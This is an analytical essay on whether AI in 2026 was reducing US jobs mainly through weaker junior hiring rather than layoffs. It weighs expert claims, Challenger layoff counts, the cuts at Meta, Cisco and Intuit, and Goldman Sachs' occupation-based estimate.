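# AI and weaker entry-level hiring: the experts' claim of May 2026 and the evidence for it

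## What the experts told CBS News in May 2026

CBS News reported in *AI job cuts are rising* (22 May 2026) that artificial intelligence may be affecting workers less through layoffs than through weaker hiring, above all for junior and entry-level roles. An employer can shrink its workforce by dismissing people or by hiring fewer people than leave. Both have the same effect on the number of jobs, but they affect different people, and the public hears much more about dismissals.

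That week, Intuit, which makes TurboTax, cut about 3,000 people, and Meta began laying off 8,000. Cisco, which makes network equipment, had just announced fewer than 4,000 cuts. All three were moving money or attention toward AI. Earlier in May, the California television station KEYT had reported the latest figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts announced job cuts. For the second month in a row, employers had cited AI more often than any other reason for cuts.

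Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026), a forecasting firm, had already told its subscribers on 18 May that AI-driven layoffs still looked limited, but that productivity gains seemed to be holding back hiring in a few sectors. In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) of the European Central Bank judged that AI had so far had little effect on total employment, but they saw growing evidence of harm to particular groups, including junior workers.

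### Four experts and their claims

Of the four experts in the article, only Daniel Keum made the claim about hiring outright. Keum, then an associate professor of management at Columbia Business School, told CBS News that AI finally seemed to be affecting labor, though not so much through extra layoffs: "The main channel tends to be reduced hiring, especially reduced hiring of junior workers." His reason was that senior people are much harder to replace. This claim describes what employers were doing in the spring of 2026, so it can be checked against data. Keum also forecast that the major impact of AI "will come from" reduced hiring of juniors.

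Keum came to the subject from the study of layoffs. The National University of Singapore, where he moved in July 2026, says he studies how legal and psychological barriers to layoffs shape the way firms innovate and respond to new technology. In his curriculum vitae, Keum (2026) lists papers on the moral cost of layoffs, managers' guilt and firing costs. If expense or guilt makes managers reluctant to dismiss people, one would expect them to adjust by leaving posts empty, so his view of AI fits a more general view of how firms behave. But CBS News quoted no study or figure from him, so the article gives only a specialist's judgment on this point, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

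Greg Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm EY, said companies were cutting labor expenses while their AI investment grew very rapidly, but he was "not entirely sure this is a replacement situation". He said investors usually dislike layoffs but respond better when a company presents them as part of its AI plans. He also said there was some displacement, but that it was not massive. CBS News quoted nothing from him about junior workers or hiring.

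Daco's own writing is further from Keum's position. In *Four AI misconceptions that deserve greater scrutiny*, a paper for business leaders with data up to May 2026, Daco and Butman call the evidence of widespread displacement limited. They also report that hiring in the information sector, which includes software publishers, has trended higher since early 2023. This doesn't contradict Keum's claim, since a sector can hire more people overall and fewer beginners, but it doesn't suggest it either.

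Clarence Lee, a technology entrepreneur, said that blaming AI for job cuts helps companies "frame a complex picture into a simple message that is easily understood". CBS News called him a professor at Cornell's SC Johnson College of Business, but eCornell, the university's online-course arm, describes him as a former assistant professor of marketing there who studied how consumers adopt digital goods. His expertise is therefore in how people respond to new technology. His remark is relevant to how far to trust company announcements, but it isn't evidence of how many junior workers companies hired.

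Ken Matos, an organizational psychologist and director of insights at HiBob, which sells human-resources software, said people who lose their jobs don't necessarily get the new ones because "the roles are different". He expected hiring to rebound after companies complete their big AI investments. For now, he said, they were moving "labor dollars into tech investment", and he hoped the money would move back once the technology was in place. Keum's explanation is that employers need fewer juniors because AI makes them easier to replace, but on Matos's account the juniors' salaries have gone to pay for AI, whatever it can or can't do.

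The article attributes to "some economists" the general thesis that AI is affecting jobs less through mass layoffs and more through weaker hiring. Among the people it names, the support for this thesis comes from Keum, a management scholar. Daco, the only one of the four who works as an economist, did not state it. Their views are compatible because Keum was comparing layoffs with hiring, while Daco was judging the size of AI's effect, and a small effect can still come mostly through hiring. Two technology workers interviewed by CBS News, a Meta product designer who had just lost his job and a Google engineer, held views close to Daco's. Both saw companies embracing AI, but neither thought that it was simply taking over people's jobs.

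The reporter supplied most of the numbers. Daco said that about 10% of firms use AI to produce goods and services. The reporter cited Challenger's count of nearly 50,000 announced job cuts linked to AI so far in 2026, roughly 17% of all announced cuts. The reporter also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that over the past year AI reduced payroll growth, the net monthly change in the number of jobs on employers' payrolls, by roughly 16,000 jobs a month and so raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. Another figure the reporter cited was Boston Consulting Group's projection that up to 15% of US jobs could disappear over the next five years. The Goldman Sachs estimate appears directly before Keum's first quotation, but CBS News did not attribute it to him.

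### How employment can fall without layoffs

Keum's claim depends on some bookkeeping. Employment changes by the difference between two flows, the people whom employers add to their payrolls and the people who leave them:

change in employment = hires − separations

separations = quits + layoffs and discharges + other separations

"Other separations" are retirements, deaths, departures because of disability, and transfers to another site of the same firm. These definitions come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which reports a monthly survey of about 21,000 American workplaces. The bureau's preliminary estimate for December 2025 is that employers had 5,293,000 hires and 5,251,000 separations, so employment grew by 42,000. About 3.2 million of the separations were quits, 1.8 million were layoffs and discharges, and 285,000 were other separations.

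The net change is tiny compared with the number of hires and separations. If employers had hired 1% fewer people that month, about 53,000, without dismissing anyone extra, the gain of 42,000 would have become a loss of about 11,000. An effect the size of the Goldman Sachs estimate could therefore come from reduced hiring and go unnoticed in the month's figures. Hires and separations have changed little since. In October 2026, there were 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

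So many people leave their jobs voluntarily that an employer who wants a smaller staff can often shrink it by attrition, which means not replacing those who leave. Current employees keep their jobs, but the people who would have been hired next lose out. Many of them are young, because people starting their careers depend on new hiring.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) illustrate how strong the effect on the young can be with an occupation in which every employer stops hiring at all levels of seniority for a year and lays off no one. If the occupation has similar numbers of workers at each age, employment among those aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, while employment in every other age group stays level. This happens because the 25-year-olds, a quarter of the youngest group, turn 26 and move into the next one, and employers hire no one to replace them. Each older group also loses its oldest workers,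 but it gains others from the group below. Someone who saw only the employment figures would conclude that something had singled out the young, even though employers had treated all ages alike.

Decisions not to hire are also hard to see from outside a company. Most American employers with 100 or more staff must give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, according to the Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. The law doesn't require notice when a company decides not to hire. Vacancy statistics miss these decisions too, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job opening only if a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

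Meta is unusual because it announced that it was cancelling some planned hiring. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, reported for NPR in April that the company would lay off about 8,000 people and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. In May, CBS News mentioned the 8,000 layoffs but not the unfilled roles.

Even when job openings appear, they are a poor guide to hiring. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that in October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, the kind of white-collar work that seems most vulnerable to AI. Over the same month, the hires rate for the whole economy (hires as a percentage of employment) stayed at 3.4%, and the layoff rate stayed at 1%, near its historic low. Such a low layoff rate is consistent with Keum's account, in which the damage happens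 elsewhere, but it is equally consistent with AI having done no damage.

Economy-wide rates can't settle the matter, so researchers compare groups of workers, usually by sorting occupations by AI exposure. This is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist, so an occupation can score high even if hardly any employer in it uses AI. *Research on AI and the labor market*, from the American think tank Brookings, warns that results can depend on which measure of AI a researcher picks, and that exposed occupations may differ from others in other ways, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic.

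Newspaper readers can also easily misunderstand a "fall" that comes from comparing groups. In an invented example, an exposed occupation and an unexposed one each start with 100 young workers, and three years later they have 102 and 110. Employment in the exposed occupation has risen, but it has fallen relative to the other because it is about 7% below the 110 it would have reached had it kept pace. That shortfall is the relative employment gap, and it can widen for years without anyone losing a job.

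Whether absolute employment figures show growth or decline can depend on the starting date. Daco and Butman note that employment in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting fell by roughly 4% over three years but was still nearly 30% above its 2019 level.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody in the article set out the whole argument. Put together from what the experts said and what the reporter added, it has six premises:

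1. **Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs.** Daco and Lee both gave the reason: naming AI suits the employer, whether or not AI does the work.
2. **AI's net effect on payrolls is negative but small.** The number here is the Goldman Sachs estimate. Daco's remark that there is some displacement, but no massive dislocation, points the same way without a number.
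3. **The effect falls mainly on the young.** Keum said "junior workers". Most data sets record age more reliably than experience, so studies often substitute workers aged 22 to 25, which leaves out the 40-year-old who has just changed careers.
4. **The effect comes through reduced hiring more than through layoffs.** This is Keum's central claim.
5. **Junior work is easier to automate than senior work.** The article credits this to "experts"; Keum is the only one whom it quotes on the point.
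6. **AI is the cause, and not something else that happened at the same time.** No expert in the article argued for this. CBS News itself named geopolitical tensions, shifting US tariffs and general economic uncertainty as pressures that could be holding back hiring.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Employers may well exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs because AI has so far had little effect on anybody's job, in which case Daco and Lee are right and Keum is wrong. Young workers can also lose ground even if their work is no easier to automate than anyone else's. In Iscenko and Millet's example, a general hiring freeze is enough to cause this. A fall in young people's employment, however carefully measured, is therefore weak evidence that AI does junior work especially well. It would be better evidence if employers had cut their hiring of beginners by more than their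 hiring of experienced people in the same occupation.

"Because of AI" is also ambiguous. Keum's remark about who is hard to replace suggests substitution, in which AI takes over a worker's tasks, rather than augmentation, in which it makes the worker more productive. Matos described a budget decision. The reporter also mentioned that some companies may be delaying recruitment while they work out how AI changes their staffing needs. All three would lead to fewer junior hires and would be hard to distinguish using employment data alone.

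These explanations differ in what should happen next. That is a separate question from whether the six premises were true in May 2026. A company that is waiting will eventually decide. A company that has diverted its wage budget into technology may move the money back, as Matos hopes. But if AI does the work that juniors used to do, there is no obvious reason for the old posts to return, and a recovery would have to come from new kinds of junior work. Matos expected a rebound. Keum expected the major impact to come through reduced junior hiring, but CBS News did not quote him on how long that would last.

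## What layoffs blamed on AI do and do not show

The nearly 50,000 AI-linked job cuts in the CBS News article come from a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The firm adds up the cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. It therefore attributes a cut to AI when the employer names AI as the reason. The count is not an independent measure of what caused each cut, as HRD America noted in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

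CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and explains economic releases to traders, warns that Challenger doesn't separate cuts due soon from cuts due years ahead, or layoffs from posts that an employer plans to lose through attrition. Challenger also leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a long period, and it doesn't adjust its count for seasonal patterns. If an employer announces that a department will shrink as people leave, Challenger records a job cut, even though this is what Keum calls reduced hiring.

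### The article's figures

From January to April 2026, employers announced 300,749 job cuts and named AI for 49,135 of them, or 16%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April. CBS News gave the share as roughly 17%, a harmless difference that probably arose because the reporter divided the rounded figures, 50,000 by 300,000.

Employers cited AI for 21,490 job cuts in April, 26% of the month's total and more than for any other reason. Over the first four months of the year, however, AI ranked third, behind market and economic conditions (53,058) and closings (52,187). Cuts attributed to AI were still rising fast, and in those four months they nearly matched the 54,836 recorded in all of 2025.

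The article also didn't mention that total announced cuts were half those of a year earlier, when employers had announced 602,493 by the end of April. Most of the fall was in government cuts. Government bodies announced 282,227 cuts in the first four months of 2025, when the federal cost-cutting drive known as DOGE was eliminating jobs, and 11,419 in the same months of 2026. Private employers and non-profits announced about 289,000 cuts, down roughly 10% from about 320,000 a year earlier, but they blamed AI for many more of them.

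All of these numbers are small compared with the roughly 1.8 million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. The AI-attributed cuts of April 2026 come to a little over 1% of that total, even if every cut was a layoff and took effect at once.

### Three meanings of "because of AI"

When an employer attributes a job cut to AI, software may now be doing the work (substitution). The employer may instead be moving the money to something else, such as data centers or engineers who build AI products (reallocation), in which case the old work may stop. Or AI may be only a convenient explanation for a cut the employer would have made anyway, because demand was weak or there were too many managers.

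A company can be doing all of these at once, and Challenger counts them in a single category. Only substitution supports Keum's view that junior people are easier to replace than senior ones. If a company merely labels its cuts as AI-related, they are not evidence that AI has affected anyone's job.

The three companies in the news that week all explained themselves at some length.

Meta is the clearest case of reallocation. Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told staff in April that the cuts would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", in a memo that Ruwitch quoted. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had projected record capital spending for the year and announced several multibillion-dollar deals with AI partners. Meta also moved more than 7,000 employees to an AI-focused project, according to Business Today (2026), so it was redirecting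 people as well as money. Running more efficiently could include some substitution of AI for workers, but Gale did not say that AI could do the work of the 8,000 people who were leaving.

Cisco chief executive Chuck Robbins announced the cuts in the same email as record quarterly revenue of $15.8 billion. He wrote that Cisco would invest in silicon, optics, security and its employees' use of AI. CBS News quoted only the part about employees' use of AI, which makes Cisco look more like a company replacing people with AI tools than the full list does. Finance chief Mark Patterson told investors that it was "really not a savings-driven restructure" and that the company was realigning its resources (CFO Dive, 2026). He expected the restructuring to cost up to $1 billion before tax. During the record quarter, the operators of the largest data centers ordered $1.9 billion of AI infrastructure from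 Cisco. AI is in large part a market for Cisco's products, and firms moved staff toward their fastest-growing markets long before AI.

Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said of the company's layoffs, "None of it had to do with AI." eWeek's *Intuit Cuts 3,000 Jobs, Putting Spotlight on Tech's AI Restructuring Wave* (2026) reports that he said this on CNBC's *Mad Money*, while SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the same words to a conference call with analysts. He seems to have made the point more than once that day, since The Stack's *Not about AI* quotes a differently worded denial from the earnings call.

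Goodarzi's memo to staff, which Intuit (2026) published in full, largely supports the denial. It has five reasons for the cuts:

- too many layers of management;
- too many roles devoted to coordinating other people's work;
- a wish to bring teams together in fewer offices;
- overlap between TurboTax and Credit Karma, a personal-finance business that Intuit had finished integrating;
- a shift of resources from areas such as Mailchimp, its email-marketing service, to the company's "Big Bets".

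Only the last of these involves AI, because one of the Big Bets is to expand Intuit's "AI-native platform". This is a reallocation of resources and a modest part of the whole.

A remark by finance chief Sandeep Aujla fits the denial less well. Aujla wanted more employees dealing with customers, and said the work was now "around managing agents as opposed to, you know, managing a set of people". Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. If employees are going to manage software instead of colleagues, then AI is part of the reason the company needs fewer managers, even if it hasn't taken over any manager's job.

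Reporters nevertheless linked Intuit's cuts to AI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Intuit to cut 17% of global jobs to streamline operations, memo shows* (2026) mentioned the company's AI efforts in its first sentence. HRD America's *AI-driven tech job cuts hit two-year high, leaving HR leaders to adapt* (2026) listed Intuit's 3,000 among May's AI-related reductions. Challenger's April report gives totals for each reason but doesn't list the employers, so an outsider can't check how Challenger would classify a case like this one. Intuit's cuts could reasonably go under restructuring, closings or AI, and 3,000 jobs are enough to noticeably change a month's totals for those categories.

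Nobody at the three companies claimed that AI now did the departing workers' jobs. This is only weak evidence against substitution, since executives who want to keep staff and reassure customers have reason to avoid saying that AI replaced workers. But it does mean that the best-known cuts of May 2026 lend substitution little support. They are also poor evidence about juniors. Beginners rarely hold management posts, and Aujla told Estrada (2026), in *Intuit CFO on why the company is simplifying its structure*, that the cuts affected all layers of management. The roles he singled out were project management and business operations.

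### Whether the money is gone either way

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the April report that whether or not individual jobs "are being replaced by AI", "the money for those roles is." Matos similarly told CBS News that labor dollars were moving into technology.

This is surely right for the person who has lost the job, to whom the distinction between substitution and reallocation makes no practical difference. It fits Meta well, but it less clearly describes Cisco and Intuit. At Cisco, Patterson said that savings were not the purpose. Intuit spent $1.6 billion in one quarter on buying back its own shares, as Estrada reported, and raised its dividend by 15%. A company that can afford this is not dismissing people because AI spending has left too little money for their wages. It may well have wanted to spend less on wages, but in that case AI spending is competing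 with payments to shareholders for the money.

Reallocated money also pays other people's wages. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that worldwide corporate investment related to AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They also estimate that American construction jobs exposed to data centers have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off product designers will take them.

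Reallocation doesn't explain why juniors in particular should suffer. Juniors are paid less, so an employer that wants to free up money saves more from each senior employee who leaves. Juniors might still bear the burden, because an employer can avoid the cost of dismissing people by not hiring instead. Intuit gave its departing American employees 16 weeks' pay plus two more weeks for every year of service, whereas Meta owed no severance when it dropped 6,000 open roles. An employer looking for money to spend on AI would therefore cut vacancies first, at the expense of beginners. If so, Keum could be right that the main channel is reduced hiring but wrong about the reason.

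### Whether investors reward the label

If Daco's signalling argument is right, a company's shares should do better after a layoff that it blames on AI than after a similar layoff that it doesn't.

In May 2026, two companies explained their job cuts differently, and their shares moved in opposite directions. Cisco tied its cuts to the AI era, and its shares rose by roughly 20% in after-hours trading, according to KTVU's *Cisco to cut thousands of jobs* (2026). A week later, Intuit said its cuts had nothing to do with AI, and its shares closed 20% lower the next day, according to Insider Monkey's *Here's What Jim Cramer Said About Intuit (INTU) Before The Stock's Crash*.

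The comparison is almost worthless because both companies published quarterly results on the day they announced the cuts. Cisco's earnings were better than analysts had expected. Insider Monkey reported that Intuit's revenue was slightly below analysts' estimates, though Estrada wrote that it beat them. Intuit's tax business had also struggled with low-income customers who prepare their own returns. Investors were also worried that AI agents could disrupt software companies like Intuit, whose shares had already lost much of their value that year, whereas Cisco sells equipment to the people building AI. A serious test would compare many layoff announcements that named AI with many that didn't, leaving out any that coincided with earnings.

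Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced that it would move from footwear to AI, according to CBS News in *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026). This shows that investors sometimes bid up a company's shares when it mentions AI, which gives managers a motive to mention it. But Allbirds was changing its business, so its share price isn't evidence about how investors react to layoffs.

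Surveys of employers might help, since managers have less reason to impress investors when they answer a questionnaire. In January 2026 the job-search company Resume.org found that 56% of hiring managers expected layoffs at their organization that year. AI or automation tied with reorganization as the most common reason, at 17% each, according to HRD America's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026). If companies cited AI only for public effect, managers would probably mention it less in a survey. But managers may be repeating what their companies tell them, and we can't tell from a question about expected layoffs whether AI caused any.

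Some people in the industry think AI is almost entirely an excuse for these layoffs. According to a Fortune headline of 31 March 2026, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for cleaning out companies that were 75% overstaffed. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in people believing that they don't destroy jobs.

Intuit doesn't fit the simple form of the signalling argument well. It had an AI strategy, partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and 3,000 layoffs to explain, yet its chief executive, Goodarzi, repeatedly denied that these were AI layoffs. The denial may also have been a signal. Goodarzi was telling CNBC's viewers that people don't rely on large language models to do their taxes, and saying that AI had replaced 3,000 of his own employees would have undermined that message. If companies choose their explanation to suit their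 audience, some will exaggerate AI's part and others will play it down. Daco and Lee have good reason to distrust the announcements, but this doesn't establish that the total is too high.

### The count from May to December

After the CBS News article, the number of job cuts attributed to AI rose to a record, fell almost to zero, and then rose again. The table shows Challenger's count through 2026. Where two months share a row, the figures are the later running total minus the earlier one.

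| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June–July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% |
| August–September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

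Layoffs blamed on AI reached 38,579 in May, the highest monthly figure on record, and fell to 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year, as Lichtenberg reported. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of Challenger's report by the Chinese financial site 中财网, gives the totals for November and for the year to date. The year-to-date total is 160% higher than the total for the same months of 2025.

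Between May and October, AI-attributed cuts fell by 97% from 38,579, while cuts for all other reasons fell by only about a quarter, from 58,427 to 42,729. Changes in the technology or its use can't explain this difference. Companies kept using AI over the summer, and Goldman's economists, drawing on a Census Bureau survey, put the share of American workplaces using it at 25% and still rising. AI is also unlikely to have run out of workers to replace by October.

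Large, irregular announcements explain much of the movement. Meta's 8,000 cuts alone are more than six times October's entire AI count. Fortune (2025) described Challenger's data as known to be volatile, and splitting the total by reason makes the parts more volatile than the whole.

Some of the rest may reflect changes in which reasons employers prefer to give. At the end of April, AI was the third most common reason given for the year's cuts. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低* (李, 2026) reports that it was the most common by the end of September. A month later, market and economic conditions had overtaken it, with 130,531 cuts to AI's 121,401. An employer facing high costs and spending heavily on AI could truthfully give either reason, and might choose whichever sounded better that month. This would produce swings like those in the table, but so would a few big companies happening to announce cuts in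 the same month, and we can't tell the two apart from the totals alone.

The monthly count of layoffs attributed to AI varies too much for a single month to show a trend. It set a record in May, had fallen by October, and in November was more than 16 times October's figure. Lichtenberg wrote on 4 December that the count had "gone flat", citing October's figure, although Challenger had published the November report a day earlier. The eleven-month total is more useful than any single month for judging AI's effect on jobs, but more than half of it came from March, April and May.

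Announced job cuts can also rise while actual job losses fall. In the week that Challenger reported a 71% jump in announced cuts for November, new claims for unemployment benefits were 181,000, the lowest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data company Lightcast, told HRD America that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse.

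The count may also miss layoffs caused by AI. Ed Yardeni, who runs an economic research firm, pointed to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing 150,000 more layoffs in professional and business services in March 2026 than a year earlier. That increase is about ten times the number of cuts that employers across the economy blamed on AI that month. Yardeni took it as some evidence of job losses from AI. But the comparison covers only two months, and the sector also includes cleaning firms and temporary-staffing agencies. The increase shows that many layoffs can fall outside Challenger's AI category, but not that AI caused them.

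Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, keep their own tally, in which companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Challenger, which began tracking AI as a separate reason for layoffs in 2023, had counted about 193,000 by the same month. The totals are close, and the figures for October 2026 nearly match, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate. Both tallies record what companies announced, so they would share any error that comes from companies exaggerating or concealing AI's part. Goldman's tally also leaves out hiring freezes, positions that are never opened and teams that shrink by attrition, as Lichtenberg noted, and these are where Keum expects to find the effect. Goldman's separate estimate of AI's net effect on payrolls comes from a model, not from adding up announcements.

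### Cuts outside technology

CBS News reported in May that, according to economists, most of the recent AI-related layoffs were in the high-tech sector. This was consistent with the figures then available. Technology companies had announced 85,411 cuts by the end of April, more than the 49,135 that employers across all industries had attributed to AI. Chemical companies were an exception. They had announced 4,975 cuts, and Andy Challenger said that AI was the reason they cited most, although foreign competition was also hurting them.

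By November the description no longer fitted. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts that month (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Other industries must therefore have announced at least 14,043, or two-thirds, of the month's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, even if technology companies blamed AI for all of theirs. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger said that AI "was back in a big way" and that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing it, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

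Andy Challenger singled out Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, and the insurer Allstate. He said these employers were tying AI and automation to long-term plans for how work gets done. Neither company's main business is selling AI. When Cisco cites AI for layoffs, it may mean that it wants to build more equipment for AI customers, but Procter & Gamble has no such business to move its staff into. The plans Challenger described are closer to replacing workers with AI than anything Meta, Cisco or Intuit said in the spring. They are the best evidence in the 2026 announcements that employers who blame layoffs on AI sometimes mean that it is replacing workers.

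November is only one month, and a single company may account for much of its AI count. Procter & Gamble's plan covers 7,000 jobs (Puri, 2026, *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*). If Challenger put all of them under AI, they make up a third of November's AI count. The plan is to automate work in product supply, the part of the company that makes and moves its goods. Factories were automating such work long before chatbots, and it is very different from the junior office jobs that most people have in mind when they worry about AI and beginners.

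Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Over four years, it could make much of that reduction by not replacing workers who leave. The cuts would then mainly affect people it would otherwise have hired in 2028 or 2029, though they were recorded as job cuts announced in November 2026.

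## The estimate that AI costs 16,000 jobs a month

The Goldman Sachs estimate in the CBS News article is based on changes in employment, so it should capture hires that never happened, which layoff counts miss. Elsie Peng, an economist at the bank, produced it in early April 2026. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), a summary for the public, gives the two results that CBS News repeated: 16,000 fewer jobs a month and an unemployment rate 0.1 percentage point higher.

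Peng inferred the figure of 16,000 jobs a month from employment changes in occupations with different exposure to AI, not from a direct count. The estimate therefore depends on the exposure scores and on assumptions about how employment in those occupations would have changed without AI.

### How Peng scored occupations

Most exposure scores don't distinguish between work that AI could do and work that it could only assist. Goldman Sachs points out that customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI. But designers do less structured work and have to visit sites more often, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them. If AI destroys customer service jobs and creates interior design jobs, a study that uses a single exposure score may find no effect.

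Peng therefore combined an existing score for displacement by AI with an index of complementarity, meaning how far AI can support the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. The index comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund. They started from O*NET, an American government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, and picked 11 job features that might stop people from handing the work over to AI, such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of a mistake. They added the amount of training each occupation requires, grouped all of these into six components and averaged the components. The result, θ, runs from 0.31 for people who cut and trim materials by hand to 0.78 for oral surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

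They then used θ to mark down a standard exposure score:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Hand trimmers keep their whole exposure score, the median occupation keeps 73% of its score, and oral surgeons keep 53% of theirs. Lawyers and telemarketers start with similar exposure, but telemarketers end up with a much higher risk of substitution.

In Goldman's version, telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors have the highest substitution risk. Education workers, judges and construction managers have the most potential for augmentation.

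Such scores involve a good deal of judgment. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the 11 features themselves and weighted the six components equally because so little was known about how employers would adopt AI. They also warned that complementarity might protect fewer workers as AI improved and people came to trust it. The basic exposure scores can also disagree. The one they used correlated positively with most others but negatively with their reconstruction, based on the published description, of an earlier measure by Goldman's Joseph Briggs and a co-author.

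A more serious limitation for the claim about junior workers is that everyone in an occupation has the same score. Lawyers score high for augmentation, whether they are first-year associates who review documents or partners who argue in court. If AI replaced the associates and helped the partners, the occupation would still score high for augmentation.

### From scores to jobs

Peng next compared the scores with employment and unemployment, using what Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* describes as occupation-level federal data. The tool was a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. In its simplest form, a regression for this purpose would be:

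employment growth = a + b × substitution score + c × augmentation score + other influences

The term a is the growth of an occupation with zero for both scores. If b is negative, occupations with higher substitution scores grew more slowly. Multiplying b by each occupation's substitution score and number of workers, then adding up the results, gives the model's estimate of the change in jobs due to substitution.

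In an example with invented numbers, 10 million people work in occupations that AI could easily take over, and employment there grows by 1% in a year while it grows by 2% elsewhere. The shortfall is 100,000 jobs a year, or about 8,300 a month, even though employment in those occupations rises.

The table shows Goldman's figures and the annual totals and shares calculated from them. The shares are based on a labor force of 168 million, the figure AEI, a Washington think tank, used in August 2025.

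| | Jobs per month | Jobs per year | Share of labor force | Goldman's effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | −25,000 | −300,000 | 0.18% | +0.16 points |
| Augmentation | +9,000 | +108,000 | 0.06% | −0.06 points |
| Net | −16,000 | −192,000 | 0.11% | +0.1 points |

Both 0.16 and 0.1 have appeared in print as Goldman's estimate of AI's effect on unemployment. The 0.16 figure counts substitution alone, as does the figure of 25,000 jobs. Its resemblance to the net loss of 16,000 jobs is a coincidence.

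The shares and the unemployment effects nearly match, as expected if most of the missing jobs leave somebody looking for work. The small difference for substitution could be rounding, or some people who would have had those jobs may have stayed in college or stopped looking, so the unemployment rate does not include them.

Revisions to the monthly jobs report can be larger than AI's estimated effect. In December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its payroll figures for September and October down by a combined 78,000, as Lichtenberg reported. The revisions averaged 39,000 jobs a month, more than twice Peng's estimate of AI's total effect, 16,000 jobs a month.

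### The limits of comparing occupations

A regression on exposure scores can show that employment grew more slowly in high-scoring occupations, by how much, and whether chance could plausibly explain the difference. Concluding that AI caused the difference requires assuming that employment in these occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as in the rest, after allowing for the regression's other variables. That is hard to believe for telephone operators, whose numbers were shrinking long before chatbots. It is also doubtful for any office occupation in which employers over-hired during the pandemic and later cut back.

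Comparing occupations also misses any effect AI has on all of them equally. If AI made the country richer and raised demand for every kind of worker by the same percentage, a would rise but b would not change, so the estimate would include none of the jobs AI created. Pizzinelli and colleagues stress that their scores rank occupations against one another and cannot show how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. The total of 25,000 jobs therefore also depends on which score an economist treats as unaffected by AI.

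Peng thought the true loss was probably smaller than 16,000 a month. The estimate doesn't fully capture hiring for data-center construction, or the extra demand for workers when AI raises productivity and incomes. CBS News left this caveat out.

The construction jobs that AI created are missing from the sum, and they may also inflate the estimate of the jobs it destroyed. Electricians and pipefitters are hard to replace with software, so they are in the group that the model compares with clerks. When AI spending creates work for electricians, employment in that group grows faster and clerks seem to fall further behind. Other errors can make the estimate too low. If the scores are only a rough guide to what AI can do in each occupation, a regression will usually understate how strongly AI and employment are related.

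In December 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Goldman's Ronnie Walker as still seeing no relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes across the economy. Four months later, his colleague Peng split exposure into two parts and found a relationship. The split is sensible, and the effect may have grown in the meantime. But economists who try several measures will sometimes find a relationship by chance, so it matters whether other researchers find it too.

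Other evidence is mixed. Morgan Stanley, which also separated jobs by type of exposure, concluded that AI had added at most 0.1 percentage point to the unemployment rate, according to Axios. This agrees with Peng, but studies that use the same method tend to have the same faults. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) were more cautious, finding in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that effects on the labor market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed".

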